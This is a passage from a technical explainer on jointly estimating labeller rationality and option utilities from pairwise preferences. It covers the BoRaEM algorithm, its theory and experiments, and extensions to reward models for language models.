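or 1/4 when η is zero. The value falls as the log-odds grow in either direction: 0.231 at η = ±1, 0.190 at ±2 and 0.120 at ±4. After a vertical shift, the parabola with this κ touches the log σ curve at the current η and lies on or below it everywhere else. Any change that raises the sum of the parabolas must therefore raise the true log-likelihood by at least as much.

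**The β update.** With κ and the utilities fixed, the best β for labeller k is

β_k = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i d_i²)

where both sums run over that labeller's choices. Suppose a labeller has made three choices, with fitted gaps of 1, 1 and −1, so they agreed with the current utilities twice and disagreed once. The sum of the gaps is 1 and the sum of their squares is 3. If β starts at 1, κ is 0.231 for all three choices, and the new β is 1/(2 × 3 × 0.231), or 0.721. At that β, κ is 0.240, and the formula gives 0.695. The values tend to ln 2, or 0.693, at which the model predicts two agreements in three. Two updates are enough to get within 0.3% of the answer.

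**The utility update.** With κ and the βs fixed, the best utilities solve a system of linear equations, Hu = b. The entries are

- H_jj = Σ β²κ over all comparisons that include option j
- H_jl = −Σ β²κ over the comparisons between j and l
- b_j = ½ (Σ β over j's wins − Σ β over j's losses)

Suppose a labeller with β = 2 picks A over B and one with β = 0.5 picks B over A. A pooled fit would give A and B equal utilities. Starting from equal utilities, κ is 1/4 for both choices, and the equations reduce to (4 + 0.25)/4 × gap = (2 − 0.5)/2, which puts A ahead by 0.71. Recalculating κ raises the gap to 0.81, and further iterations converge to about 0.86. The system has a single solution, up to the choice of zero point, as long as chains of comparisons by labellers with non-zero β link all the options.

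BoRaEM repeats the two updates several times with the same κ. It then rescales the utilities and βs by its usual convention and recalculates κ. It stops when a round improves the average log-likelihood per choice by less than one in a million.

Exact updates make BoRaEM faster than the logistic version of Jin and colleagues' method, which uses gradient steps. On 250,249 comparisons of face photographs, *Finding the Signal in the Spam* reports running times of 6.6 seconds for BoRaEM, 83 seconds for the gradient method and 0.9 seconds for a pooled fit. The gradient method's time depends partly on its step sizes and stopping rules.

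The paper defines β as a number between −1 and 1, but the update formula does not enforce this range, and the rescaling can push β outside it. With the utilities of *a*, *b* and *c* scaled to a root-mean-square of 1, the more rational labeller had a β of 2.49. A β of 1 in BoRaEM's output is therefore not a perfect score.

### What BoRaEM's theory proves

The algorithm has the standard EM guarantee that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next and the estimates converge to a stationary point, where both gradients are zero. This makes it stable, but a stationary point need not be the best fit. For example, the point where all utilities and βs are zero is also stationary.

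The other result concerns the M-step, the part of each round in which BoRaEM maximises the sum of the parabolas over the βs and utilities. Because that sum involves products of βs and utilities, the alternating updates could stop at a poor local maximum. The paper rewrites the M-step as fitting a rank-one matrix, the table of these products, to a list of targets. It then uses an existing theorem about such problems to show that, under the paper's assumptions, every local maximum is close to the best one.

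The assumptions restrict all utilities to between −0.1 and 0.1, and all βs to between −1 and 1. The log-odds therefore cannot exceed 0.2, so even the most rational labeller would pick the best option over the worst at most 55% of the time. BoRaEM rescales the utilities to have a root-mean-square of 1, which breaks the limit on utilities.

The theorem also assumes that no labeller's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. With 100 options, that limits each labeller to 99 different pairs. But the proof needs at least seven randomly drawn choices per option from every labeller, and far more to reach the precision the theorem requires. That many random pairs would almost certainly contain a loop, so the two assumptions cannot realistically hold together.

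Even where the theorem applies, its bound on the distance from the best solution of the current M-step is large. The bound is more than 400 times a measure of how far the targets are from any rank-one matrix, divided by the size of the target matrix. Every recorded choice has a target log-odds of at least 2 in favour of the option that won, even when choices contradict each other. Labellers who are right 55% of the time often contradict each other, so the bound is unlikely to be tight.

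Neither result shows that the estimates approach the true utilities and βs, even up to a choice of unit, as the data grow. The "true matrix" in the theorem only reproduces the targets of one round, and it changes every round. The practical case for BoRaEM therefore rests on the EM guarantee and on tests. Strictly, the EM guarantee applies only to the version without priors, because the rescaling leaves the likelihood unchanged but alters the contribution of the priors.

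### Perfect agreement and few answers

If a labeller agrees with the current utilities every time, the estimate of their β grows without bound. For a labeller who agrees on three pairs, each with a utility gap of 1, BoRaEM's successive updates move β from 1 to 2.16, 2.73, 3.11 and 3.40, and it keeps growing at a slowing rate. In the limit, the labeller's choices become hard constraints on the order of the options, which other people's choices cannot overturn. This could happen even if the labeller's three answers agreed with the utilities by luck.

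A prior on β prevents this. BoRaEM uses a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and, by default, a standard deviation of 1, which adds 1 to the denominator of the β update:

β_k = ½ Σ d_i / (Σ κ_i d_i² + 1)

The table gives the values on which the update settles when every gap has a size of 1.

| Choices that agree with the utilities | β without prior | β with prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
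| 20 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3 of 3 | infinite | 0.88 |
| 30 of 30 | infinite | 2.43 |

The prior mainly affects estimates for labellers with few answers. Its strength depends on the unit of utility. When the utilities have a root-mean-square of 1, two random options typically differ by about 1.4, and a labeller with β = 2 picks the better option 94% of the time at that gap. The default prior therefore gives low probability to labellers more accurate than that, which may underestimate experts. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* reports that results changed little across a wide range of standard deviations.

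A mean of zero also implies that a new labeller guesses at random until their answers show otherwise. In most projects, centring the prior on the average labeller's rationality would be more natural, so that a new labeller's answers start with average weight. A positive mean would also help determine the sign.

The estimate of β can easily have the wrong sign when a labeller has given few answers. A labeller with a true β of 0.5 who judges three pairs with gaps of 1 has a 32% chance of disagreeing with the true order at least twice. The estimate is then negative, with or without a zero-centred prior, and the algorithm counts the labeller's choices in favour of the options they rejected. With 30 answers, the chance that most of them disagree with the true order is about 6%. It is sensible to rule out negative βs when a developer has no reason to suspect reversed labellers.

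The paper's datasets average 61 choices per labeller for face photographs and 19 for reading passages. If a labeller with a β of 1 makes 19 choices between items whose utilities differ by 1, the standard error of the estimated β is about 0.5, even if the utilities are known exactly. Recruiting more labellers who each make 19 choices does not make any individual estimate of β more accurate.

Labellers agree with the estimated utilities partly because their own choices helped set them, which can inflate their estimated rationality, β. The effect is largest for labellers who judged options that few others saw. A developer can check a suspiciously high β by refitting the utilities without that labeller's choices and seeing whether those choices still agree with the utilities.

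Estimated utilities can also grow without limit when an option wins every comparison. Jin and colleagues prevent this by adding a virtual option with a utility of 0, which wins once and loses once against every real option. For example, if a labeller with β = 1 has preferred an option to one with a utility of 0 ten times out of ten, and the virtual results count as much as real ones, the preferred option's estimated utility is log(11/1), or about 2.4.

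With this penalty alone, the penalised loss keeps falling as the utilities shrink towards zero and the βs grow without limit. This happens because halving every utility and doubling every β leaves the predictions for real choices unchanged but brings the virtual comparisons closer to the expected 50%. The developer therefore also has to fix the unit or add a prior on β. BoRaEM does both, and adds a very weak penalty on large utilities. Another drawback, which Jin and colleagues point out, is that without known answers there is no standard for tuning the penalty's strength.

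### Starting values

The only start that always fails is setting every utility and every β to zero, because both gradients are then zero. BoRaEM starts with utilities of zero and βs of 0.8, which works only if it updates the utilities first, but the published pseudocode updates the βs first. With all utility gaps at zero, the β formula gives zero divided by zero, or exactly zero once the prior is included, and the utilities then never change.

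The starting value of 0.8 hardly matters. If all the βs start at the same positive number, doubling that number halves the utilities after the first update and leaves every prediction unchanged. Apart from the small influence of the priors, the algorithm then follows the same path. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* reports stable results for common starting values from −1 to 1, but the positive values were almost bound to give the same results. A more demanding test would start different labellers at different values and check whether the algorithm still reached the same solution.

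Starting every labeller's rationality parameter β at the same negative value leads to a solution with the same likelihood but with the sign of every utility reversed. The paper reports identical performance for starts of β and −β. If performance is measured by ranking accuracy, this is possible only when a further step corrects the sign.

Starting with equal positive βs also involves an assumption about the labellers. It has to be slightly stronger than the one Jin and colleagues describe, which is that most labellers are trustworthy. In the earlier group with βs of 0.3, 0.3 and −1, two of the three labellers are better than chance, yet the better option wins only 47% of the pooled comparisons at a gap of 1. If all the gaps are about that size, the first utility step moves the utilities in the wrong direction. The reversed labeller then appears to agree with the consensus and gains weight,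 while the βs of the two sound labellers fall towards negative values. Starting from several different points and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood would not reveal the error, because the reversed solution and the correct one fit equally well. If the developer has outside reasons to trust a labeller, giving that labeller a higher starting β can prevent the error, provided that it is high enough to correct the direction of the first step.

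## How much joint estimation improves accuracy

Theory does not guarantee that joint estimation gives better utilities than a pooled fit, so the case for it depends on experiments. Most compare the fitted ranking with a true one. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the fitted utilities put in the right order. Kendall's tau is the share in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. Without ties, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6.

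### Simulated crowds with reversed labellers

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* reports simulations with labellers who follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. It compares pooled methods, such as the Bradley–Terry fit, with three that estimate each labeller's reliability: BoRaEM, Crowd-BT and the gradient method of Jin and colleagues. Each simulation varies one quantity.

| Varied | Range | Held fixed |
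|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,000 to 100,000 | 100 options, 500 labellers |
| Labellers | 500 to 8,000 | 200 options, 25,000 comparisons |
| Options | 50 to 2,500 | 1,000 labellers, 20,000 comparisons |

(For the last row, the paper gives 20,000 labellers and 1,000 comparisons. Most labellers would then make no choices at all, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round.)

When the labellers' βs were spread uniformly between −1 and 1, the pooled methods ranked the options poorly however many comparisons they used, while the joint methods ranked them well. BoRaEM was more accurate than Crowd-BT when there were fewer than 4,000 comparisons, or eight per labeller. Its accuracy also fell more slowly as a fixed number of comparisons was divided among more labellers.

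The pooled methods fail because the average β in such a crowd is close to zero, so the labellers' choices nearly cancel out. By the earlier efficiency formula, the pooled fit uses on average only 1/500 of the information that 500 labellers give about a close pair. A hundred thousand pooled choices therefore provide about as much information as 200 choices with the right weights.

The success of the joint methods is harder to explain. In about half of all crowds drawn this way, the βs have a negative sum, and BoRaEM, which starts with equal positive βs, should then usually return the ranking upside down. Its high scores suggest that the researchers used the true ranking to choose the sign, unless their ten random draws were lucky. Few real projects have as many reversed labellers as sound ones, so these results are a poor guide to the gain to expect in practice.

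### When every labeller is better than chance

With βs between 0 and 1, the joint methods were more accurate than the pooled ones when each labeller made many choices, but slightly less accurate when data were sparse. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* attributes the loss to the extra parameters. With 100 options and 500 labellers, a pooled fit estimates 99 free numbers and a joint fit 598. At 2,000 comparisons, each labeller has made four choices. If a labeller has a β of 0.5 and judges pairs with a utility gap of 1, four choices estimate β with a standard error of about 1. The true βs have a standard deviation of only 0.29, so most of the variation in the estimated βs is noise.

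A rough calculation shows how many choices joint estimation needs. If each estimated β has a standard error of s, and these errors are independent of the choices being weighted, the efficiency of the joint fit on close pairs is about

mean of β² / (mean of β² + s²)

If the βs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, their mean square is 1/3 and, by the earlier formula, the pooled fit has an efficiency of 0.75. The joint fit does better only if s is below 1/3. At a gap of 1, getting s below 1/3 takes about 38 choices per labeller, or 19,000 comparisons in a crowd of 500.

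A different prior would probably avoid the loss of accuracy on sparse data. If all labellers have made the same number of choices, BoRaEM's zero-centred prior shrinks their weights by similar factors, so the relative weights stay almost as noisy as they would be without it. With a prior centred on the average labeller, the joint fit would approach the pooled fit as the number of choices per labeller fell.

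### How the gain grows with the spread of β

In their 2019 simulations, Jin and colleagues varied how unequal the labellers were. They used 20 options, with utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and nine labellers, three of whom were usually more rational than the other six. Each labeller could judge every pair twice, and they kept a random 20% to 80% of these choices, or 76 to 304 per labeller. They repeated each setting 100 times.

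The table gives average values of tau for some of these settings. The efficiency column applies the earlier formula to the labellers' βs.

| β of the three, β of the six | Efficiency of pooled fit | Tau with 80% of choices: pooled, joint | Tau with 20% of choices: pooled, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.879, 0.964 | 0.712, 0.882 |
| 5, 1 | 0.60 | 0.896, 0.930 | 0.768, 0.819 |
| 2.5, 1 | 0.82 | 0.863, 0.875 | 0.708, 0.702 |
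| 2.5, 2.5 | 1 | 0.933, 0.931 | 0.820, 0.807 |

The gain from joint estimation follows the efficiency closely. In the first row, with 80% of the choices, it reduces the share of misordered pairs from 6% to 2%. In the last row, where everyone is equally rational, the joint fit has nothing to gain and does slightly worse. Jin and colleagues call equal labellers the only exception to the advantage of their method, but the pooled fit was also level or just ahead in the third row when data were sparse. (A difference of 0.006 there is within the range of chance.)

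Crowd-BT, which uses a different model of how labellers err, usually scored within 0.01 of the joint Boltzmann fit. Allowing for unequal labellers mattered much more than the exact form of the model. Results with normal noise were similar.

Jin and colleagues then reversed a third of the labellers in each group. With 80% of the choices and βs of magnitude 10 and 0.25, the pooled tau fell from 0.879 to 0.614. The joint tau was 0.966, about the same as without reversed labellers.

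Joint estimation was less dependable when only 20% of the choices remained. With βs of size 5 and 0.25, its average tau across the 100 runs was 0.709, with a standard deviation of 0.380. Without reversed labellers, the average was 0.805 and the standard deviation was 0.051. The lower average and wider spread are almost exactly what we would see if about six of the runs had ended with the ranking upside down. The likely cause is that the βs started out equal, and in a few runs the pooled choices were noisy enough to send the first step in the wrong direction.

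### Faces, reading passages and countries

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* also tests these methods on two sets of real choices. In FaceAge, labellers saw photographs of two people and picked the older one, and the true ranking is by actual age. In the reading-difficulty dataset, they picked the harder of two passages, and the true ranking comes from standardised reading levels.

| | FaceAge | Reading difficulty |
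|---|---|---|
| Options | 9,150 | 472 |
| Labellers | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Accuracy, Jin and colleagues (logistic noise) | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Accuracy, BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |
| Accuracy, Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |

On FaceAge, BoRaEM corrects about 1% of the pairs that the pooled fit puts in the wrong order. However, the dataset's creators had already removed labellers who failed test questions about faces with large age differences. Such screening removes most of the possible gain from joint estimation. For example, if βs were spread uniformly between 0 and 1, removing everyone below 0.5 would raise the efficiency of the pooled fit from 0.75 to 0.96. The small gain on FaceAge is therefore weak evidence of how much joint estimation would help with unscreened crowds.

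Some people also look older or younger than they are, and no set of weights can correct a mistake that nearly all labellers make. Part of the remaining 21% error must come from such mistakes, so accuracy against true age probably understates how well every method recovers the labellers' shared utilities.

The gain on the reading passages is larger, at 1.6 percentage points, or about 5% of the misordered pairs. The original study of these passages does not specify any screening. Crowd-BT leads by 0.4 points, a modest result for the Boltzmann model. BoRaEM and the logistic version of Jin and colleagues' method fit the same model, so the tiny differences between them must come from their priors, penalties and stopping rules. The paper gives no margins of error for these accuracies.

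Jin and colleagues had used a slightly larger version of the reading data, with 490 passages and 12,728 comparisons. Without any penalty on large utilities, joint estimation raised tau from 0.330 to 0.361. They also tried three strengths of penalty, and their headline figures use the best strength for each method, which can't be chosen without knowing the true ranking. This choice doesn't explain the gain, because joint estimation was ahead by 0.023 to 0.036 at every strength. The agreement with the BoRaEM results gives some reassurance that the software works, but it adds little independent evidence because both papers use the same crowd's choices.

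For a third dataset, Jin and colleagues asked 199 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two countries had more people. Each worker judged 16 of the 105 possible pairs of 15 countries. The reported taus are 0.752 for the pooled fit, 0.771 for Crowd-BT and 0.790 for joint estimation, which correspond to 92, 93 and 94 pairs in the right order. With either of the two strongest penalties, the joint fit also ordered only 92 pairs correctly. Some countries had nearly equal populations, such as Ethiopia with 105 million people and the Philippines with 104.9 million. Each pair received about 30 answers, so most of the remaining errors are probably misconceptions that many workers shared.

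### Adding spammers

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* adds simulated bad labellers to both datasets to see what happens with less careful screening. Random choosers pick an option by chance. Position-biased labellers favour one side of the screen. Malicious labellers give inverted or misleading answers. A mixed condition contains all three in equal numbers. Each added labeller makes as many choices, on average, as an original one. The number added rises in steps from 10% to 80% of the original crowd. At 80%, the added labellers make up 44.4% of all labellers.

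On FaceAge, BoRaEM and both versions of Jin and colleagues' method ranked the faces best throughout. Crowd-BT and FactorBT, which allows for the effect of screen position, came next, though the supplement counts FactorBT among the methods that degrade. The Bradley–Terry fit and Rank Centrality lost substantial accuracy. Results on reading passages were broadly similar.

If each option is equally likely to appear on either side, a position-biased labeller's choices are unrelated to the utilities. The Boltzmann model therefore gives that labeller a β near zero, as it does a random chooser, so the conditions differ less than they appear to. At a 44.4% share, such labellers should reduce the efficiency of the pooled fit to about 0.56 if the original labellers are equally rational. With 250,000 genuine comparisons, that loss matters but is not disastrous.

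Malicious labellers do much more damage. If they are as consistent as the original labellers, the average β falls to a ninth of its former value, and the pooled choices nearly cancel out. The experiment stops just before malicious labellers become the majority. Beyond that point, joint estimation would probably reverse the whole ranking.

These spammers are also easy to detect. The FaceAge average of 61 choices is enough to distinguish a random chooser from a labeller with a β of 1, since it gives an estimate of the random chooser's β with a standard error of about 0.18 when pairs are drawn at random and utilities are in BoRaEM's usual unit. Real careless workers are harder to distinguish because they often pay attention some of the time. The experiment is good evidence that joint estimation protects a ranking from a large minority of labellers who guess or invert their answers, but not that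 ordinary crowds contain many such people.

### Testing more than the order

None of these scores measures whether the distances between utilities are right. The balanced pooled fit that compressed utilities of 0, 1 and 4 would still have an accuracy of 100% and a tau of 1. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* also reports a weighted accuracy, which gives more weight to pairs with larger true differences. BoRaEM raises it from 87.20% to 87.36% on FaceAge and from 74.33% to 75.56% on reading passages, but this score also depends only on whether each pair is in the right order.

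Rank accuracy may therefore miss much of the benefit of correcting compressed gaps. A better test would be to hold out some choices and compare the predicted probabilities with what each labeller chose. If a model had compressed the large gaps, its predicted probabilities for careful labellers would be too close to 50% on the easiest pairs.

Another approach is to use the estimated utilities in a task and measure the result. Yamagata and colleagues did this in 2024 with their advice-taking agent, and they report that joint estimation performed better. This kind of test can be sensitive to the distances between utilities as well as their order, because an agent that adds up rewards over several steps must judge whether one large reward is worth several small ones. Their abstract gives no figure for the improvement, so it is better evidence that joint estimation helps than of how much it helps.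 *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* notes that their method learns from comparisons of individual actions and does not train a neural network to score whole sequences of behaviour.

### When to expect a gain

Joint estimation helps most when labellers differ widely in rationality and each has made enough choices to reveal the difference. The earlier calculation roughly shows how these two factors trade off. The table assumes an average β of 1, a typical utility gap of 1 between the options in a pair, and no helpful prior.

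| Standard deviation of β, relative to the mean | Efficiency of pooled fit | Choices per labeller before joint estimation does better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3 |

A typical gap of 2 cuts the number of choices needed by more than half, because easy pairs reveal a labeller's β more clearly. By this estimate, the average of 19 choices per labeller on the reading passages is enough only if the labellers' βs varied by about half their mean or more, which is plausible for a crowd recruited online.

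Screening narrows the spread of β, so a developer who has already dismissed labellers who failed the test questions may need dozens of choices per labeller for joint estimation to improve efficiency by a few per cent. The experiments with FaceAge suggest that joint estimation is more useful as a replacement for screening, or as protection when screening fails, than as an addition to it.

The labellers' work must also overlap. The overlap was large in Jin and colleagues' simulations, where two labellers had about 15 judgements in common even with 20% of the choices. In the country experiment, two workers shared between two and three pairs on average, and each of the 15 countries appeared in hundreds of comparisons.

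Pooling does more serious harm when different kinds of labeller receive different material, which happens in neither design. Projects that divide the work this way could therefore gain more from joint estimation than these experiments suggest, provided the groups' material still overlaps enough.

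## Rationality estimates in reward models for language models

The photographs, reading passages and countries in the earlier experiments were each compared many times, but answers from a language model almost never are. In PRISM, a public dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries held their own conversations with language models and scored the answers, so two people rarely, if ever, judged the same pair. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, December 2025) converts these scores into choices by treating the higher-scored answer as the preferred one, which gives 42,306 pairs, or about 28 per person.

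Utility therefore has to be a function of the text. The simplest version is r = θ·φ, where φ is a list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the prompt and the answer, and θ is a list of weights shared by all labellers. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, φ contains 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 for GPT-3.

If z is the difference between the features of two answers, labeller k prefers the first with log-odds of β_k θ·z. θ can be estimated from everyone's choices together, which leaves only the rationality β_k to estimate from each labeller's own choices. Even if one labeller asks about cooking and another about tax law, their choices overlap in features if both sometimes choose between a clear answer and a muddled one.

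Twenty-eight choices per person are too few to estimate even a single parameter, β, precisely. The reward model used in *PEBS* correctly predicted 64% of choices by PRISM participants who were not in its training data. If the average β is 1, that accuracy corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.6, and 28 choices at that gap give an estimate of β with a standard error of about 0.7. Reducing the standard error to about 0.33 would take roughly 120 choices per person. Methods for this kind of data therefore have to use information from other labellers, either by making β depend on recorded characteristics or by pulling each estimate towards the average.

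### When the identifiers are missing

To estimate a β for each labeller, a developer has to know which choices came from the same person. The preference datasets PRISM and MultiPref include stable labeller identifiers, but HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training reward models, does not.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) infers the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together, then uses the reliability scores to scale the training updates. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the method uses the index of each annotation instead. The paper reports that this captures some useful differences but may add noise. It can work only if similar labellers tend to appear under the same index. If every index has the same mix of labellers, all the estimated βs are equal and the method gives the pooled fit.

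*PEBS* treats HelpSteer2's five scoring criteria, such as correctness and verbosity, as five "pseudo-raters". This tests the statistical procedure but provides no evidence about differences between people.

### Rationality as a function of the labeller's profile

Liu, Lu and Sun need no individual identifiers, provided that each choice comes with a description of the person who made it. They make rationality a linear function of that description, x:

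β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x)

Here ψ(x) is a list of known features of the profile and γ is a list of weights to estimate. The fixed term, ψ₀(x), is a known feature whose weight is always 1. The log-odds of a choice are β(x) times θ·z, and the algorithm alternates gradient steps on θ and γ.

The fixed term sets the scale, because β(x) can no longer double while θ halves. The convergence theorem therefore avoids the scale problem in Jin and colleagues' result, though it still requires starting values close to the true ones. The gradients in the printed algorithm omit the fixed term, presumably by mistake, since the scale would again be arbitrary without it.

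The choice of fixed term also determines the signs of β and the utilities, and a poor choice can reverse them. Suppose the fixed term is 1 for people with some attribute and 0 for everyone else, and that the true βs are 0.8 with the attribute and 1 without it. The attribute lowers β, but the model requires it to raise β by exactly 1. The only exact fit gives the two groups βs of −4 and −5, respectively, and reverses the sign of every utility. For PRISM, the fixed term is simply the first entry of the profile. A constant of 1 would be safer, because it assumes only that some reference group does better than chance.

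In simulations with three reward weights and two rationality weights, the estimates improved with more data and more iterations. Half of the simulated labellers tended to prefer the option with the lower reward, because their rationality β(x) had the same sign as x, which was equally likely to be positive or negative. Over 2,000 trials, the nominal 95% confidence intervals for the weights contained the true values 95.8% of the time with 200 choices and 95.2% with 600. However, the intervals were wide, with an average length of 1.26 at 600 choices, while the largest true weight was 0.5.

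The PRISM model has 2,048 reward features from the language model OPT-1.3B and a 38-entry profile that includes age, education, employment and familiarity with language models. Each coefficient is the difference in β from a baseline group.

| Characteristic | Estimated effect on β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
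| Located in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

These intervals look too narrow. A choice between answers with a utility gap of Δ carries at most Δ²/4 of information about a coefficient. With about 34,000 training choices and a gap of 1, the interval should extend at least 0.02 on either side of the estimate, even if every labeller belonged to the group in question. Typical gaps would have to exceed 3 to justify the interval for ages 55–64, but the example rewards in the paper differ by 0.02 and 1.5. The pairs are also not independent, because several can come from one person's scores for a single prompt. The theory assumes a fixed number of weights and unlimited data, but here there are only about 16 choices per weight.

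The model also gives everyone with the same profile the same β. This is useful for a new labeller with no record, but it ignores differences between, say, a careful and a careless 40-year-old nurse. The language-model experiments in the main paper don't compare this reward model's accuracy with a pooled model's, so they don't show how much β(x) improves the learned utilities.

### Confidence intervals for rewards

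What the paper adds for a developer is an estimate of how uncertain each reward is. The 95% interval for an answer with features φ is

estimated reward ± 1.96 √(φᵀS²φ / n)

where n is the number of choices and S² is the inverse of the information about θ per choice, after a deduction for having to estimate γ from the same data. In the simulations, intervals for the reward of four particular answers contained the truth 92% to 94% of the time with 200 choices and about 95% with 600.

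One use is to test whether two answers differ in reward. Liu, Lu and Sun generated answers to 805 prompts with two models, Zephyr-7B and Dolly-v2-7B, and counted a tie whenever the interval for the difference in reward included zero. In one example the rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, with an interval from −1.138 to 1.183. In another they were 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval excluded zero. Zephyr's win rate, with ties counted as half, was 50.4%, so it had 6 more wins than losses.

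The test probably finds too many ties. It adds the variances of the two rewards, treating them as independent because the answers come from different models. But both rewards depend on the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated. The correct variance uses the difference between the two feature lists, so whatever the answers have in common cancels out. In both examples the interval extends about 1.16 either side of the estimate. If the errors in the two rewards had a correlation of 0.9, it would extend only 0.37.

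The other use is best-of-N selection, in which a developer generates N answers and keeps one. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 1.4 with a standard error of 0.5, and another has 1.2 with a standard error of 0.2. The usual rule keeps the first because its estimate is higher. The cautious rule compares the lower ends of the 95% intervals, 0.42 and 0.81, and keeps the second. This guards against answers that score well only because the reward model's estimates for similar answers are imprecise.

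Liu, Lu and Sun tried both rules on up to 128 answers to each of the 805 prompts and scored the selected answers with a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B.

| N | Highest estimated reward | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound did better by 0.7% to 2.2%. Across these five sizes and three variants of best-of-N with added penalties, it did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, though the paper gives no margins of error. The choice of N mattered far more. Beyond 40 candidates the selected answers got steadily worse, and the lower bound did little to prevent this. Such a decline would be expected if a larger pool contains more answers that the reward model overrates.

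### Partial pooling

*PEBS*, a workshop paper by Arnav Raj from June 2026, takes individual raters as its unit and deals with the shortage of data by partial pooling. The idea is to compromise between an estimate from one person's data and the average over everybody, with more weight on the personal estimate when it is more precise:

weight on personal estimate = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of the true values across people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. For example, suppose the true βs vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a labeller's 28 choices suggest a β of 2 with a standard error of 0.7. The weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.49), or 0.34, so the compromise is 1.34. With 280 choices the standard error would fall to about 0.22, the weight would rise to 0.84 and the estimate to 1.84. A prior centred on the average labeller has the same effect.

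*PEBS* does not estimate β, however. It models the score that a rater gives on a 0 to 100 scale as

score = slope × reward + offset + noise

with a separate slope and offset for each rater. (The paper writes the offset as β, which has nothing to do with rationality.) The slope is the number of points that a rater adds for each extra unit of reward. If the noise is normal with standard deviation s, the rater scores the better of two answers higher with probability Φ(slope × Δ / (s√2)), which is the Thurstone formula with β equal to slope/s. A rater who starts using twice as much of the scale doubles both the slope and the noise, and β stays the same. The slope would therefore measure relative rationality only if all raters had the same amount of noise.

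A common fit, with one slope and offset for all 1,394 PRISM raters, predicted held-out scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Each rater had given between 6 and 144 ratings. Separate regressions for each rater reduced the error to 23.7, and partial pooling reduced it to 23.3, 8.6% below the common fit. Partial pooling needed 5 ratings per person to beat the common fit, while separate regressions needed 20. Partial pooling made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and people with unusual standards and few ratings may be worse off, according to the paper.

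Most of this gain is irrelevant to pairwise choices. Partially pooling the offsets alone improved results by 7.5%, and partially pooling the slopes alone improved them by 0.7%. The offset cancels when the same rater compares two answers, and a positive slope cannot change which answer scores higher, so accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without the correction. A formula had predicted the gain on four other datasets to within 0.2 percentage points. On MultiPref, where people express a preference between two answers on a five-point scale, it predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. The paper attributes this failure to the assumption that scores are normally distributed.

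In a further experiment, new models were trained by DPO on preference pairs relabelled with the corrected scores. Accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 12.9 percentage points for Mistral-7B. It is unclear what the individual corrections contributed. The uncorrected scores put nearly every pair in the same order as the corrected ones, so they would have produced almost the same labels, unless the new labels also record the size of the gap between scores.

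The results also give some reason to doubt that a β(x) based on demographics, used in place of individual estimates, would capture much of how labellers differ. Of six characteristics, including age, education and fluency in English, only gender was detectably related to a rater's offset, and it explained under 2% of the variation. None was detectably related to the slope, though slopes are not βs.

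### Rationality that depends on the topic

A doctor may judge medical answers reliably but programming answers at random. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) made β depend on the pair being compared. Each of their four simulated teachers had a field of expertise, and β fell along a bell curve as the pair moved further from the centre of that field. The teachers compared clips of a simulated cart balancing a pole or a simulated figure learning to walk.

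Asking the teacher with the highest β for each pair, instead of a random teacher, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 in the walking task and from 396 to 756 in the balancing task. The second difference could be due to chance, since each condition had only five runs and the standard deviations were above 330. Some pairs combined clips from two different teachers' fields, and no teacher judged these well. Favouring pairs of similar clips avoided this problem, but it lowered the reward in the balancing task to 580, possibly because the program learned little from similar clips. Also favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed raised it to 794.

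The program received every β as input in these tests. Daniels-Koch and Freedman left estimating expertise to others, and suggested inferring it from how a teacher's answers to similar questions vary.

Estimating a β that varies with the question is harder than estimating one β per labeller. If β could take any value for every pair, no number of choices could separate it from the utility gap. The same problem remains in part with one β per labeller and topic. Suppose every labeller's β is half as large for legal questions as for cooking. Their log-odds on legal pairs would be the same if β were equal in both topics but legal answers differed half as much in utility. Choices within a topic give the ratios between labellers' β values, but cannot be used to tell whether the whole topic is hard to judge. A reward function can make the topics comparable, as long as it gives the same features equal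 weight in both.

Later methods mostly avoid this difficulty by using other information. The 2024 method for choosing questions and labellers together assumed a known β for each category of question. Liu, Lu and Sun learn β(x), but in their application x describes the person, not the prompt. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 workshop paper by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan that adjusts β by how difficult a comparison seems, judged from signals such as clicks and time spent or from a model's prediction.

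### Lowering β for biased choices

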